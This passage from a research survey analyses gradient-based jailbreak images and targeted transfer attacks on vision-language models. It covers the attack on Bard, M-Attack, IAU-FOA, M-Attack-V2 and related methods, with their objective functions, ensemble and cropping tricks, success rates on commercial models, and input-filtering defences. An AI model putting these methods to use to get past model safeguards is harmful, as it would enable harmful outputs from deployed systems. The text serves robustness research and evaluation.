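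*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) found the same lack of transfer with Chameleon, a model that converts images into tokens without a pretrained encoder such as CLIP. Universal images computed on the 7-billion-parameter version had a 0% success rate on the 30-billion version. On LLaVA-1.6, they raised the success rate only from 8.8% to 10.0%, which is one more request out of 80.

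In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) found a sharp divide between groups of victim models. They computed jailbreak images on LLaVA-1.5 with a perturbation budget of 32/255 and tried either one image per request or up to 100 different images. They counted an answer as a success only if it contained no refusal phrase and a classifier judged it harmful. The table gives their results for ordinary gradient descent on 100 harmful instructions.

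| Victim | One image | Up to 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 53% | 84% |
| Idefics3 | 36% | 53% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 26% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 1% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 1% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to architecture. They class the first three models as adapter-based, meaning a connector links an encoder to a language model. They class Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision as early-fusion models, which process images and text through a common tokeniser. That classification is doubtful for Qwen2.5-VL, because its predecessor has a separate encoder and connector that Wang and colleagues could fine-tune independently.

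Differences in safety training may explain the divide better. InstructBLIP, whose Vicuna language model had no safety training, has the highest rates even though its encoder and connector both differ from LLaVA's. Lin and colleagues, like Niu and colleagues, give no success rates without the attack, which weakens their results. A model that sometimes complies without an attack will also comply with more requests over 100 attempts. On AdvBench, another set of requests, 100 images gave a rate of 35% on LLaVA-1.6. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model complied with 21% of AdvBench requests without any attack, in separate tests with a different judge.

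### Are there too many possible images?

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image jailbreaks may fail to transfer because the optimiser has too many degrees of freedom. GCG chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of at most 160,000, which allows roughly 10¹⁰⁰ strings. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 values, each with 256 possible levels, which allows about 10 to the power of 1.9 million images. A huge number of these may jailbreak the surrogate, nearly all by exploiting something peculiar to it. This would explain why eight models are no harder to jailbreak than one.

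Qi and colleagues had made a similar calculation for a smaller image to argue that images are easier to attack than text. Using the number of possible images to explain the lack of transfer is new, but that number can't fully explain it. Image classifiers accept just as many possible images, yet targeted attacks on them can transfer. So can attacks that optimize an image to match a reference picture in a VLM's encoder. The type of objective must therefore matter too.

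The ensemble results also support this. Eight dissimilar surrogates impose as many conditions on an image as eight similar ones, but only the similar ones led to transfer. If images failed to transfer only because the optimiser had too few conditions to satisfy, the dissimilar ensembles should have helped at least a little. Transfer apparently requires conditions that the victim model shares.

A smaller perturbation budget doesn't help either. In the fine-tuning experiments on Qwen2-VL, success on models with a changed encoder stayed at zero with every budget, and tighter budgets gave no consistent advantage on the other models. This is only a weak test of the conjecture, because a budget of 16/255 still allows up to 33 levels per value, or about 10 to the power of 1.2 million possible images at the size Schaeffer and colleagues used.

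If the conjecture is right, restricting the kind of image should help more than restricting the size of the change. Cui and colleagues tested such restrictions in an attack called UltraBreak. Their constraints favour smooth patterns that still work after the image is moved, rotated or resized. They also replaced the usual loss with one that favours answers close in meaning to the target over exact wording, and added text telling the model how to begin its answer. They computed a single universal image using only Qwen2-VL, and its visible pattern partly resembles lettering.

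The next table gives success rates on AdvBench, as judged by a language model. The "added text only" column comes from the ablation that removes the image but apparently keeps the added instruction.

| Model | Plain request | Added text only | Image without constraints | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (surrogate) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 71.9% |
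| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the text alone already succeeds in 91% of cases, so the image adds almost nothing, and an average that includes this model exaggerates the image's effect. The attack does transfer from a single surrogate to the other three victim models, including GLM-4.1V, which comes from a different developer. These results are the best evidence against treating the 2024 study's findings as a general limit on image jailbreaks.

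The results support the degrees-of-freedom conjecture only in part. Adding the constraints raised success considerably on all three victims, as the conjecture predicts. But with the constraints and the usual loss, Qwen2.5-VL complied with only 2.9% of requests. Compliance reached 35.8% only with both the constraints and the looser loss, so requiring exact wording appears to have been an obstacle too. Later theoretical work, discussed below, looks for the cause in how models represent images rather than in how many images there are.

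Cui and colleagues also tried the attack on three small commercial models, after removing the most harmful requests. Success rose from 26% with plain requests to 39% with the attack on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. They did not test the added text alone, so part of the gain on these models may come from the text.

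## Attacks on commercial models of unknown design: Bard and M-Attack

Nobody outside the company can check whether a commercial model contains the surrogate's encoder. Researchers who attack such models therefore usually optimize each image against several encoders, hoping that an image that fools all of them will also fool the victim. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini, this way in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* Later papers on targeted attacks cite their 22% success rate, but it includes any description that gets the main object wrong, whether or not it matches what the attacker chose.

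### What the 22% on Bard measured

Their main attack pushes the image's embeddings away from where they started:

maximise Σᵢ ‖ fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x) ‖², keeping every pixel value within ε of the original.

Here x is the original photograph, x′ is the altered one, and f₁ to f₃ are the encoders of ViT-B/16, CLIP and BLIP-2. The attack is untargeted because the objective doesn't specify what the model should see in the altered image. Dong and colleagues altered 100 photographs with a budget of 16/255 and asked Bard to describe each one. They counted an attack as successful only if Bard got the main object wrong, not if it just got the colour, number or background wrong.

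Their second attack makes BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 more likely to output a chosen sentence. They used a targeted loss because a picture has many correct descriptions, and making one less likely would leave the model free to give another. But they scored the answers by the same rule as before, so the 10% on Bard is again the share of answers that got the main object wrong. They don't report how often Bard described the chosen content.

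The team also sent the images from the first attack to three other services:

| Service | Main object wrong | Image rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% |
| GPT-4V (OpenAI) | 45% | 0% |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 26% | 30% |
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | 86% | 0% |

Without an attack, the services made this kind of error on at most 4% of the photographs. Refusals make the services' error rates under attack hard to compare. Bing Chat refused 30% of the altered images because it detected noise in them, and it got the main object wrong in 37% of those it answered. Dong and colleagues think GPT-4V's rate is higher because it describes such images vaguely instead of refusing them. Some of GPT-4V's 45% may be vague answers rather than confident mistakes.

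Dong and colleagues suggest that the embedding attack did better than the sentence attack because commercial and open models have similar encoders but very different language models. That would fit the poor transfer of exact-output attacks on open models. However, the two attacks differed in the number of encoders used as well as in the loss. The sentence attack was optimized on BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which all share one encoder, while the embedding attack was optimized on three encoders.

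### Finding an image that suits every surrogate

In a test on 20 photographs, the embedding attack fooled Bard more often with each added encoder, though the counts were tiny. It succeeded on at most one photograph with a single encoder, on two or three with two encoders, and on four with all three.

A simple ensemble attack lowers the average of the surrogates' losses, but this average can be low even when an image works extremely well on one surrogate and hardly at all on the others. Dong and colleagues instead used the common weakness attack (CWA), which looks for an image that works on all the surrogates.

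Suppose pᵢ is the altered image that works best on surrogate i. For another image x close to it, the loss on that surrogate is roughly

Lᵢ(x) ≈ Lᵢ(pᵢ) + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ),

where Hᵢ describes how sharply the loss curves around pᵢ. The second term is what the attacker loses by using one image for every surrogate instead of the best image for each. It is small if the loss is flat around pᵢ, or if the surrogates' best images lie close together. CWA favours both. If several different encoders have their best images in the same area, an unknown encoder may well have one nearby too, and a flat loss means that the attack doesn't have to hit it exactly.

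The team's attack, SSA-CWA, combines CWA with the spectrum simulation attack (SSA). SSA alters the image's frequencies during the computation, which makes one surrogate behave like several slightly different ones.

Commercial services also have components besides the VLM, such as the filter Bard used to reject photographs of faces. Dong and colleagues attacked this filter using three open face detectors as surrogates. At 16/255, they succeeded on 4% of photographs from a collection at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and 8% from one at 250 by 250. At 32/255, the rates were 7% and 38%. They conclude that attacks work better at low resolution, but the two collections also differ in other ways.

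*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested SSA-CWA on newer commercial models with chosen targets and the same budget. The attack made GPT-4o describe the target in 9% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 4%. The models and scoring differ from those of 2023, but these low rates suggest that causing errors in Bard was much easier than making it give a chosen description would have been.

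### Why earlier images failed

Li and colleagues developed M-Attack after studying images from AttackVLM, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA that had failed to produce the target description on commercial models. The pixel changes in these images followed a nearly uniform distribution, which they take as a sign that the perturbation has no clear structure. The models also often gave vague descriptions, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

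The reported share of vague answers was around 20%, but it varied greatly between victim models. On GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 it ranged from 6 to 29%, depending on the attack. On Gemini 2.0 it was 45% for AttackVLM and about 75% for the other two attacks. Gemini evidently detected that something was wrong with most of these images but couldn't identify what they were supposed to show.

The point about uniform distributions is less convincing. A distribution of pixel changes doesn't depend on where the changes are, so a perturbation that contains a clear picture can have the same distribution as noise. M-Attack's perturbations look roughly uniform by this measure. Values spread evenly between −16 and 16 have an average size of 8 and a root mean square of 9.2. M-Attack's changes have an average size of about 7.7 and a root mean square of about 9.2, based on the figures that Li and colleagues report.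 SSA-CWA's changes average about 15, so nearly all of them are close to the limit. The position of the changes probably matters more. The team's heatmaps show that the changes spread over the whole image without cropping, whereas M-Attack concentrates them towards the centre.

In their conference slides, Li and colleagues add a third problem, which is that earlier attacks relied too much on the similarity between whole images.

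### Matching crops instead of whole images

M-Attack keeps AttackVLM's idea of matching a reference image but changes what the encoders see. At every step it cuts a random piece out of the altered image, enlarges the piece to full size, and compares it with a random piece of the target picture r:

maximise (1/m) Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(crop(x′)), fⱼ(crop(r)) ), again with every pixel value within ε of the original.

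The main experiments use three CLIP encoders as surrogates (m = 3): ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and the much larger ViT-g-14. Each encoder divides an image into patches, and the last number in its name is the patch width in pixels.

Each piece covers at least half of the image, so any two pieces overlap. If the pieces are square, they all include the middle 17% of the image. The centre therefore has to resemble the target in every piece, while areas near the edge appear in only some. Li and colleagues argue that the overlap keeps the target's content consistent and that the differences between pieces add detail.

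M-Attack's success depends mainly on cropping the altered image. In its ablation, attacks that didn't crop the altered image mostly failed, whereas leaving out the crop of the target made only a marginal difference. Using one encoder instead of three reduced success by about 40%.

### The best match on the surrogates transferred worst

Li and colleagues compared versions of the attack by the similarity between the altered image and the target, measured with the surrogates. The version without cropping reached the highest similarity but had the lowest success rate on commercial models. In 2023, AttackVLM's text matching had likewise fitted the target much better than image matching on the surrogate but transferred worse.

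Without cropping, each pixel enters the encoder in the same place at every step, so the attack can rely on a pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with that encoder's grid of patches. Such a pattern raises the similarity quickly but has little effect on an encoder with a different grid. Cropping and enlarging moves each pixel to a different place in the grid, at a different scale, so the pattern stops working. The attack then has to find changes that resemble the target wherever they fall, which is harder, so the similarity on the surrogates ends up lower.

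A comparison with other random transformations fits this explanation. Rotating or shifting the image also moves the pixels, and both gave decent results. Success was much lower with random colour changes, which leave the pixels in place. Li and colleagues instead argue that cropping, rotation and shifting work because they preserve local detail. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations, which may both be partly right. Transforming blocks of the image (SIA) had brought a similar jump in success in the tests of AdvDiffVLM on open models.

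The team also treats each image as a collection of pieces and shows mathematically that, under certain conditions, the cost of matching pieces with pieces is no higher than that of matching whole images, and is often lower. But this cost is computed only with the surrogate's embeddings, so a low cost doesn't show how well the images match under another encoder. The experiment also casts doubt on whether a closer match improves transfer, since the closest match between whole images transferred worst.

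### Results on commercial models

Li and colleagues tested all the attacks on 100 photographs, resized to 224 by 224 pixels. AttackVLM used one surrogate at a time, and the table gives its best result on each victim. The researchers used a language model to judge success, as described below.

| Attack | Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 16/255 | 2% | 1% | 1% |
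| AdvDiffVLM | No limit per pixel | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| SSA-CWA | 16/255 | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| AnyAttack | 16/255 | 42% | 48% | 23% |
| M-Attack | 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| M-Attack | 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| M-Attack | 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |

AttackVLM had done well on several open models when the surrogate apparently matched the victim's encoder, but it hardly ever worked on these three commercial models, even with twice the budget.

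M-Attack is the first of these attacks to succeed on most images against any of the three models. Halving its budget lowers its success rate only slightly on GPT-4o but almost to zero on Claude 3.5.

Wang, Luo and colleagues independently tested M-Attack in combination with their own SGHA-Attack. Their success rates at 16/255 were between 3 and 16 percentage points lower than Li and colleagues' but ranked the three models in the same order, confirming that targeted images can transfer to some commercial models most of the time. The two teams' results differ much more for smaller changes. At 8/255, Li and colleagues succeeded on 82% of images against GPT-4o, while Wang, Luo and colleagues succeeded on only 20%. They used a third as many optimisation steps at that budget as at 16/255, and their pictures and scoring may also have differed from Li and colleagues'. The 82% is best treated as uncertain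 until someone explains the gap.

### How a judge and a list of keywords score the same answers

Li and colleagues test an attack by having the victim model describe both the altered image and the target picture. A language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.3 counts as a success. Using the victim's own description of the target avoids penalising a model for its style. The rule also seems to produce few false positives, since AttackVLM's images, which had almost no effect, rarely passed it.

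But 0.3 is a low bar. The instructions to the judge define a rating of 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", with the same general theme but different descriptions. Li and colleagues also ran M-Attack on 1,000 images and reported the results at several thresholds:

| Minimum rating | Meaning according to the judge's instructions | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
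| 0.3 | Related, same general theme | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | Same subject, but another perspective or missing details | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | Same subject and core meaning | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | Same subject, highly related descriptions | 23.4% | 15.0% | 1.7% |

On GPT-4o, a quarter of the images passed at a threshold of 0.3 but failed at 0.5. For an attacker who needs the model to name the right subject, the relevant success rate is closer to 61% than to the "over 90%" in the paper's title. Even at the team's own threshold, the rate was 87% in the larger sample, compared with 95% in the sample of 100. With only 100 images, a gap of that size could occur by chance, but not often.

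The second measure is the keyword matching rate (KMR). Li and colleagues labelled each target picture by hand with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o then looks for each keyword, or a word of similar meaning, in the victim's description, and the team checked a fifth of its decisions by hand. An attack passes the loosest of the three thresholds if at least a quarter of the keywords match, which in practice means one keyword. The middle threshold requires half of them and the strictest requires all. These are the results for 100 images at 16/255:

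| Victim | Judge's ASR | A quarter of the keywords | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% | 78% | 59% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode | 35% | 30% | 20% | 6% |

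In the first row, the judge counts 95 images as successes, but GPT-4o's descriptions mention all the keywords for at most 13 of them. For at least 13 of the 95, the description matches too few keywords to meet even the loosest threshold.

The strictest score probably understates the attack, because a model that sees the target picture of a child eating cake may well describe a birthday party without mentioning that anyone is eating. Li and colleagues don't give keyword scores for the target pictures themselves, which would show the highest rate an attack could reach. They don't give them for unaltered photographs either. AttackVLM's images matched at least a quarter of the keywords in 4 to 9% of cases, but the judge passed no more than 2% of the images, so a few of the matches at the loosest threshold may be coincidences.

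The choice of measure matters less when comparing attacks. M-Attack beats every earlier attack on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 under both measures and at every threshold. On Claude 3.5, the results are close enough for the choice to matter. AnyAttack was slightly ahead of M-Attack on the 1,000 images at a threshold of 0.3 (21.1% to 19.4%) and slightly behind at 0.5 (4.6% to 5.5%).

### Ensembles of like and unlike encoders

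Li and colleagues can't inspect the commercial models, but they can change the surrogates and see which victim models are affected. They first removed each of the three CLIP encoders in turn. All the rates below come from the same settings. These were not the best settings for Claude 3.5, so its rate with all three encoders is 26% here instead of 29%.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
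|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without ViT-B/16 | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without ViT-B/32 | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| Without ViT-g-14 | 66% | 39% | 17% |

Attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 depend most on ViT-g-14, while attacks on Claude 3.5 depend most on ViT-B/32. Li and colleagues attribute this to patch size. They argue that ViT-g-14, which has the smallest patches, adds fine detail to the perturbation, while ViT-B/32, which has the largest, adds overall structure. This is plausible, and their pictures of the perturbations support it. But ViT-g-14 is also much larger than the other two surrogate models, so model size could also explain the difference.

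A more direct test of architecture compares an ensemble of CLIP encoders with one that includes BLIP-2. The CLIP-only ensemble was probably ViT-B/32 with ViT-g-14, a pair that succeeded on 85% of images against GPT-4o, 76% against Gemini 2.0 and 17% against Claude 3.5. When the team added BLIP-2 instead of another CLIP encoder, success rose on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 but fell on Claude 3.5. They conclude that no single set of surrogate models works best against every victim model.

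Success did not rise on all three models, which suggests that mixing unlike encoders does not always force the attack to find more general features. Zou, Liu and colleagues, who study ensemble attacks in general, point out that the gradients of unlike surrogates have widely different directions, which makes it hard to find a change that suits all of them. M-Attack averages the gradients, so an encoder whose gradient points in a different direction can cancel part of what the others contribute. CWA tries to avoid this problem by looking for a solution common to all the surrogates.

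BLIP-2 may also not differ much from the other models in the ensemble. Its encoder, which comes from EVA-CLIP, is also a vision transformer trained on captioned images, and it uses 14-pixel patches. Adding it therefore gives the ensemble another encoder with small patches. Judging by the table above, that alone could help on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 and reduce the influence of ViT-B/32, on which success against Claude 3.5 depends. Patch size can thus explain the result without any effect of architecture. An encoder trained without captions, such as DINOv2, or a convolutional network would have been a stronger test.

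### Why Claude was harder to attack

Success rates in these tests vary more between companies than between models from the same company. OpenAI's three models are all at 94 or 95%, Google's two at 78 and 81%, and Anthropic's three between 29 and 37%. With 100 images per model, the differences within each company are too small to be meaningful. Li and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart share the same vision components, and that the reasoning happens only in text. This would explain why o1 resists the attacks no better than GPT-4o. They infer this from the success rates, since the companies haven't disclosed their encoders.

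Li and colleagues also conjecture that Claude 3.5 responds to consistent overall content, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 respond more to detail. The importance of ViT-B/32 supports this, and so does a test with much smaller crops, which capture detail but little of the overall scene. In that test, the success rate fell to 57% on GPT-4o and 63% on Gemini 2.0, but to 0% on Claude 3.5. Their third argument is weaker because they report in the appendix that Claude 3.5 was easier to attack when the target picture was left whole, but in the main text that cropping the target worked slightly better, though not significantly so.

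The conjecture describes which images work on Claude 3.5 but doesn't explain why so few do. Claude 3.5's encoder may differ more from CLIP than the other companies' encoders do. The comparison with AnyAttack gives this some support. M-Attack more than doubled AnyAttack's success rate on GPT-4o but made almost no difference on Claude 3.5, which suggests that better use of CLIP encoders can't overcome the remaining obstacle there. But Anthropic may also process images differently before they reach the encoder, or may have trained its models to resist adversarial changes. SGHA-Attack lost most of its effect on several open models after ordinary JPEG compression, so a low success rate can occur without an unusual encoder.

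M-Attack also has a low success rate against a later generation, Claude 4.0, succeeding on only 8% of images. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) raised this rate to 30% with a revised version of the attack in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*.

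## Matching image patches across unlike encoders: FOA-Attack and its successors

M-Attack compares random pieces of two images, but each surrogate reduces each piece to one vector first. FOA-Attack (2025) adds a comparison of vectors that describe parts of the image. Several attacks from 2026 build on this idea or add surrogates unlike CLIP, and they have been tested on commercial models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

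### What one vector leaves out

Most of the attacks described so far match only the vector that summarises the whole image, not the patch vectors. Very different sets of patch vectors can give nearly the same summary, so the optimiser can converge on whichever set is easiest to reach on the surrogate. Another encoder combines its patches differently, so its summary may barely move towards the target.

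Comparing patches one by one is unreliable because the dog in the original photograph and the cat in the target picture are rarely in the same place, so two patches at the same position often show unrelated things. Many patches, such as those of a clear sky, are also nearly identical.

### Clusters and optimal transport

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, extend FOA-Attack into a new attack called IAU-FOA. Both attacks sort the patch vectors of each image into clusters of similar vectors and represent each cluster by its average. On each surrogate, they then minimise

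The attack minimizes 1 − cos( s(x′), s(r) ) + λ · Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · ( 1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ) ) while keeping every pixel value within ε of the original.

Here x′ is the altered image, r is the target image and s is the summary vector. The aᵢ are the altered image's clusters, the bⱼ are the target's, and λ sets the weight given to the clusters. Pᵢⱼ determines how strongly the attack pulls cluster aᵢ towards cluster bⱼ.

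These weights come from optimal transport. Each cluster of the altered image starts with an equal share of some mass, and each cluster of the target must receive an equal share. P specifies how much mass to move between each pair of clusters so that the sum of mass moved times dissimilarity is as small as possible.

Suppose the photograph shows a dog on sand, the target shows a cat on a sofa, and each image has two clusters. The costs below are invented for illustration.

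| | Cat | Sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sand | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Transport requires the cat and the sofa to each receive half of the mass. Without this constraint, each cluster would go to its nearest counterpart, so the dog and the sand would both go to the cat, and nothing would pull the image towards the sofa. Sending the dog to the cat and the sand to the sofa has a transport cost of ½ · 0.2 + ½ · 0.7 = 0.45, while the opposite pairing has a cost of 0.55. The attack therefore changes the pixels so that the dog's patches look more like a cat and the sand's more like a sofa. In practice the solver smooths the plan, so the other two pairs also get some weight.

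The sand and the sofa have little in common, yet half of the mass has to move between them. Jia and colleagues argue that such forced matches rely on chance similarities in one surrogate. IAU-FOA lets a cluster send less than its full share, with a smaller penalty if the cluster has no good match. With their settings, the sand's share of the total weight in this example falls from 50% to about 19%.

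They also prove that, under certain conditions, one step with optimal transport brings the victim closer to the target than one step that weights all pairs equally. One condition is that pulling the right pairs together also helps on the victim and pulling the wrong pairs together doesn't. This comes close to assuming that the attack transfers, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish transfer to any commercial model. The theorem also covers only the version with fixed shares, not the relaxed one that IAU-FOA introduces.

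Both attacks add up the losses from several surrogates and adjust each surrogate's weight during the attack. They give more weight to surrogates on which the image's similarity to the target has just risen by a larger factor. AdvDiffVLM instead gives less weight to the surrogates on which it progresses fastest.

IAU-FOA's other addition is to compute each step on five copies of the image that differ in brightness and colour balance. The perturbation then has to work on all five, which should make it depend less on the statistics of one encoder's usual input.

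### IAU-FOA on commercial models of 2026

The main experiment pairs 1,000 photographs with 1,000 target pictures from MS-COCO and uses a perturbation budget of 16/255. The surrogates are three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 (trained on images alone) and InternVL3-1B, a small open VLM. GPT-4o judges success as in M-Attack's tests, but with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.3.

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested five models that were then recent. They ran the two strongest rival attacks with the same surrogates.

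| Victim | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Mean | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

IAU-FOA's mean is 21.5 percentage points higher than MPCAttack's, mostly because of its lead on the three GPT models. On Claude Opus 5, it leads by only 7.3 points.

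On six slightly older commercial models, IAU-FOA averages 75.0%, from 67.2% on GPT-5.4 to 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8. These rates are a somewhat less reliable guide to how the attack would do on a new model, because Jia and colleagues chose several of its settings by testing on the same six models. They report no such tuning on the five models in the table.

For the six older models, the image pairs on which the attack succeeded were only slightly more alike to begin with than those on which it failed. The CLIP similarity between the unaltered photograph and the target averaged 0.475 for successes and 0.466 for failures.

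IAU-FOA also succeeded on 82 to 91% of images against six open VLMs. Two of these, InternVL3-14B and InternVL3-78B, are in the same family as the surrogate InternVL3-1B, so their rates of 91.0% and 87.1% are weak evidence of transfer between unlike architectures. LLaVA-1.6, at 88.5%, has a CLIP encoder, so it is related to three other surrogates. Without these three models, the average drops only from 86.3% to 83.7%, so related surrogates can't account for most of the success.

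### Which parts of the attack matter

Jia and colleagues removed one component at a time and tested the results on 100 pairs and the six older commercial models.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IAU-FOA | 81% | 92% | 85.5% |
| Without matching clusters | 55% | 78% | 69.2% |
| Transport with fixed shares | 75% | 85% | 81.2% |
| Without brightness and colour changes | 50% | 79% | 67.5% |
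| Equal weights for all surrogates | 73% | 82% | 80.0% |

Matching clusters and varying the image's brightness and colour contribute by far the most. The kind of variation matters less, since Admix, an older technique that blends in parts of other images, reaches a mean of 81.8% and provides most of the improvement over using no variation.

The evidence for the finer mechanisms is weaker. Random surrogate weights gave 81.7%, slightly better than equal weights, so a gain of a few points doesn't show that a weighting rule is useful. On the three models used to compare forms of transport, letting all clusters send less than their share did not improve on fixed shares. Only the version that adapts to match quality did better, by about four points.

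FOA-Attack itself improves little on M-Attack. On 1,000 pairs and with the same surrogates, it averages 39.7% on the six commercial models, compared with 34.8% for M-Attack. Yet removing the clusters from IAU-FOA lowers its score by 16 points. Perhaps matching clusters helps much more in combination with varied brightness. But even without the brightness variations, which makes it close to FOA-Attack in design, IAU-FOA scores 67.5% on a sample of 100 pairs. The sample explains roughly ten points of the difference from FOA-Attack, since the full attack also scores about ten points higher on it than on 1,000 pairs. The adaptive transport explains about four more. Around 13 points must come from settings that the ablation didn't vary.

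### Filtering the image before the model sees it

Jia and colleagues also applied six defences to the altered images before sending them to the six older models. The rates are averages over 100 pairs.

| Defence | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Fewer colour levels (4 bits) | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 56.7% | 73.7% |
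| ComDefend, a compression network | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a reconstruction network | 38.2% | 58.7% |

JPEG compression reduces IAU-FOA's success by only five points, whereas SGHA-Attack lost most of its effect on several open models at the same quality setting. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, works about as well as the two trained networks. None of the six defences stops the attack on most images.

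Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 against DiffPure, a more drastic defence that purifies images with a diffusion model. With light purification, the attack still succeeded on 72% of images against GPT-4o. Heavier purification reduced this to 7%, but at that strength the diffusion model comes close to generating a new picture.

### M-Attack-V2, MPCAttack and PRAF-Attack

M-Attack-V2 still compares only summary vectors, but tries to make M-Attack's steps more consistent. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients from two successive crops are nearly orthogonal, even when the crops overlap heavily. A slight shift in the crop changes which pixels fall into each patch of a vision transformer, and this changes the gradient everywhere. M-Attack-V2 therefore averages the gradients from several crops at every step. It also crops the target much less and adds a few real photographs similar to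 it, so that the goal changes less from step to step.

Their tests use 100 pairs, a budget of 16/255 and the looser threshold of 0.3. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 60% of images against GPT-6 Astra, 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol, 95% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 40%, 40%, 88% and 85% for M-Attack. GPT-6 Astra's descriptions contained all the target's keywords for only 20% of the images. Participants told to look for alterations identified 42% of M-Attack-V2's images at 16/255 and wrongly flagged 2% of the unaltered ones. At 8/255, they identified 27% and wrongly flagged 7%.

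MPCAttack combines encoders that were trained in different ways. According to Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, it merges their features and matches them contrastively to reduce the bias of any one kind of surrogate. It uses the same five surrogates as IAU-FOA. The choice of surrogates helps. When Zhao and colleagues added InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 to their CLIP ensemble, M-Attack-V2's success rate rose from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. It is less clear how much MPCAttack's way of combining surrogates adds. With the same surrogates as MPCAttack, M-Attack-V2 reached 74% on GPT-6 Astra, compared with 48% for MPCAttack. In tests by Jia and colleagues, the two attacks performed equally well on the GPT models, and MPCAttack did better on Gemini.

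PRAF-Attack, which Wang and colleagues introduce in the same paper, takes transferable features from intermediate encoder layers whose gradients point in a similar direction to the ensemble's overall gradient. In those layers it matches patches at the same position and ignores the least similar ones, a simpler method than optimal transport. It also starts with a coarse version of the target and adds detail in stages. With the same surrogates and threshold as IAU-FOA, it succeeds on 60.8% of images against GPT-5.4, compared with IAU-FOA's 67.2%. In a test with 100 pairs, removing the intermediate layers lowered its success from 69% to 36% on GPT-5.4, but only from 94% to 90% on LLaVA-1.6. Intermediate layers had already helped SGHA-Attack on open models, probably with surrogates matched to the victims. Here they also help on commercial models, to which nobody could have deliberately matched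 the surrogates.

### What different surrogates reveal about the victims

Zhao and colleagues also ran M-Attack-V2 with just two surrogates at a time. These runs settle whether a surrogate must be trained on captions, as CLIP was, a question M-Attack left open.

| Pair of surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 81% | 5% |
| CLIP, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 92% | 6% |
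| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 91% | 16% |
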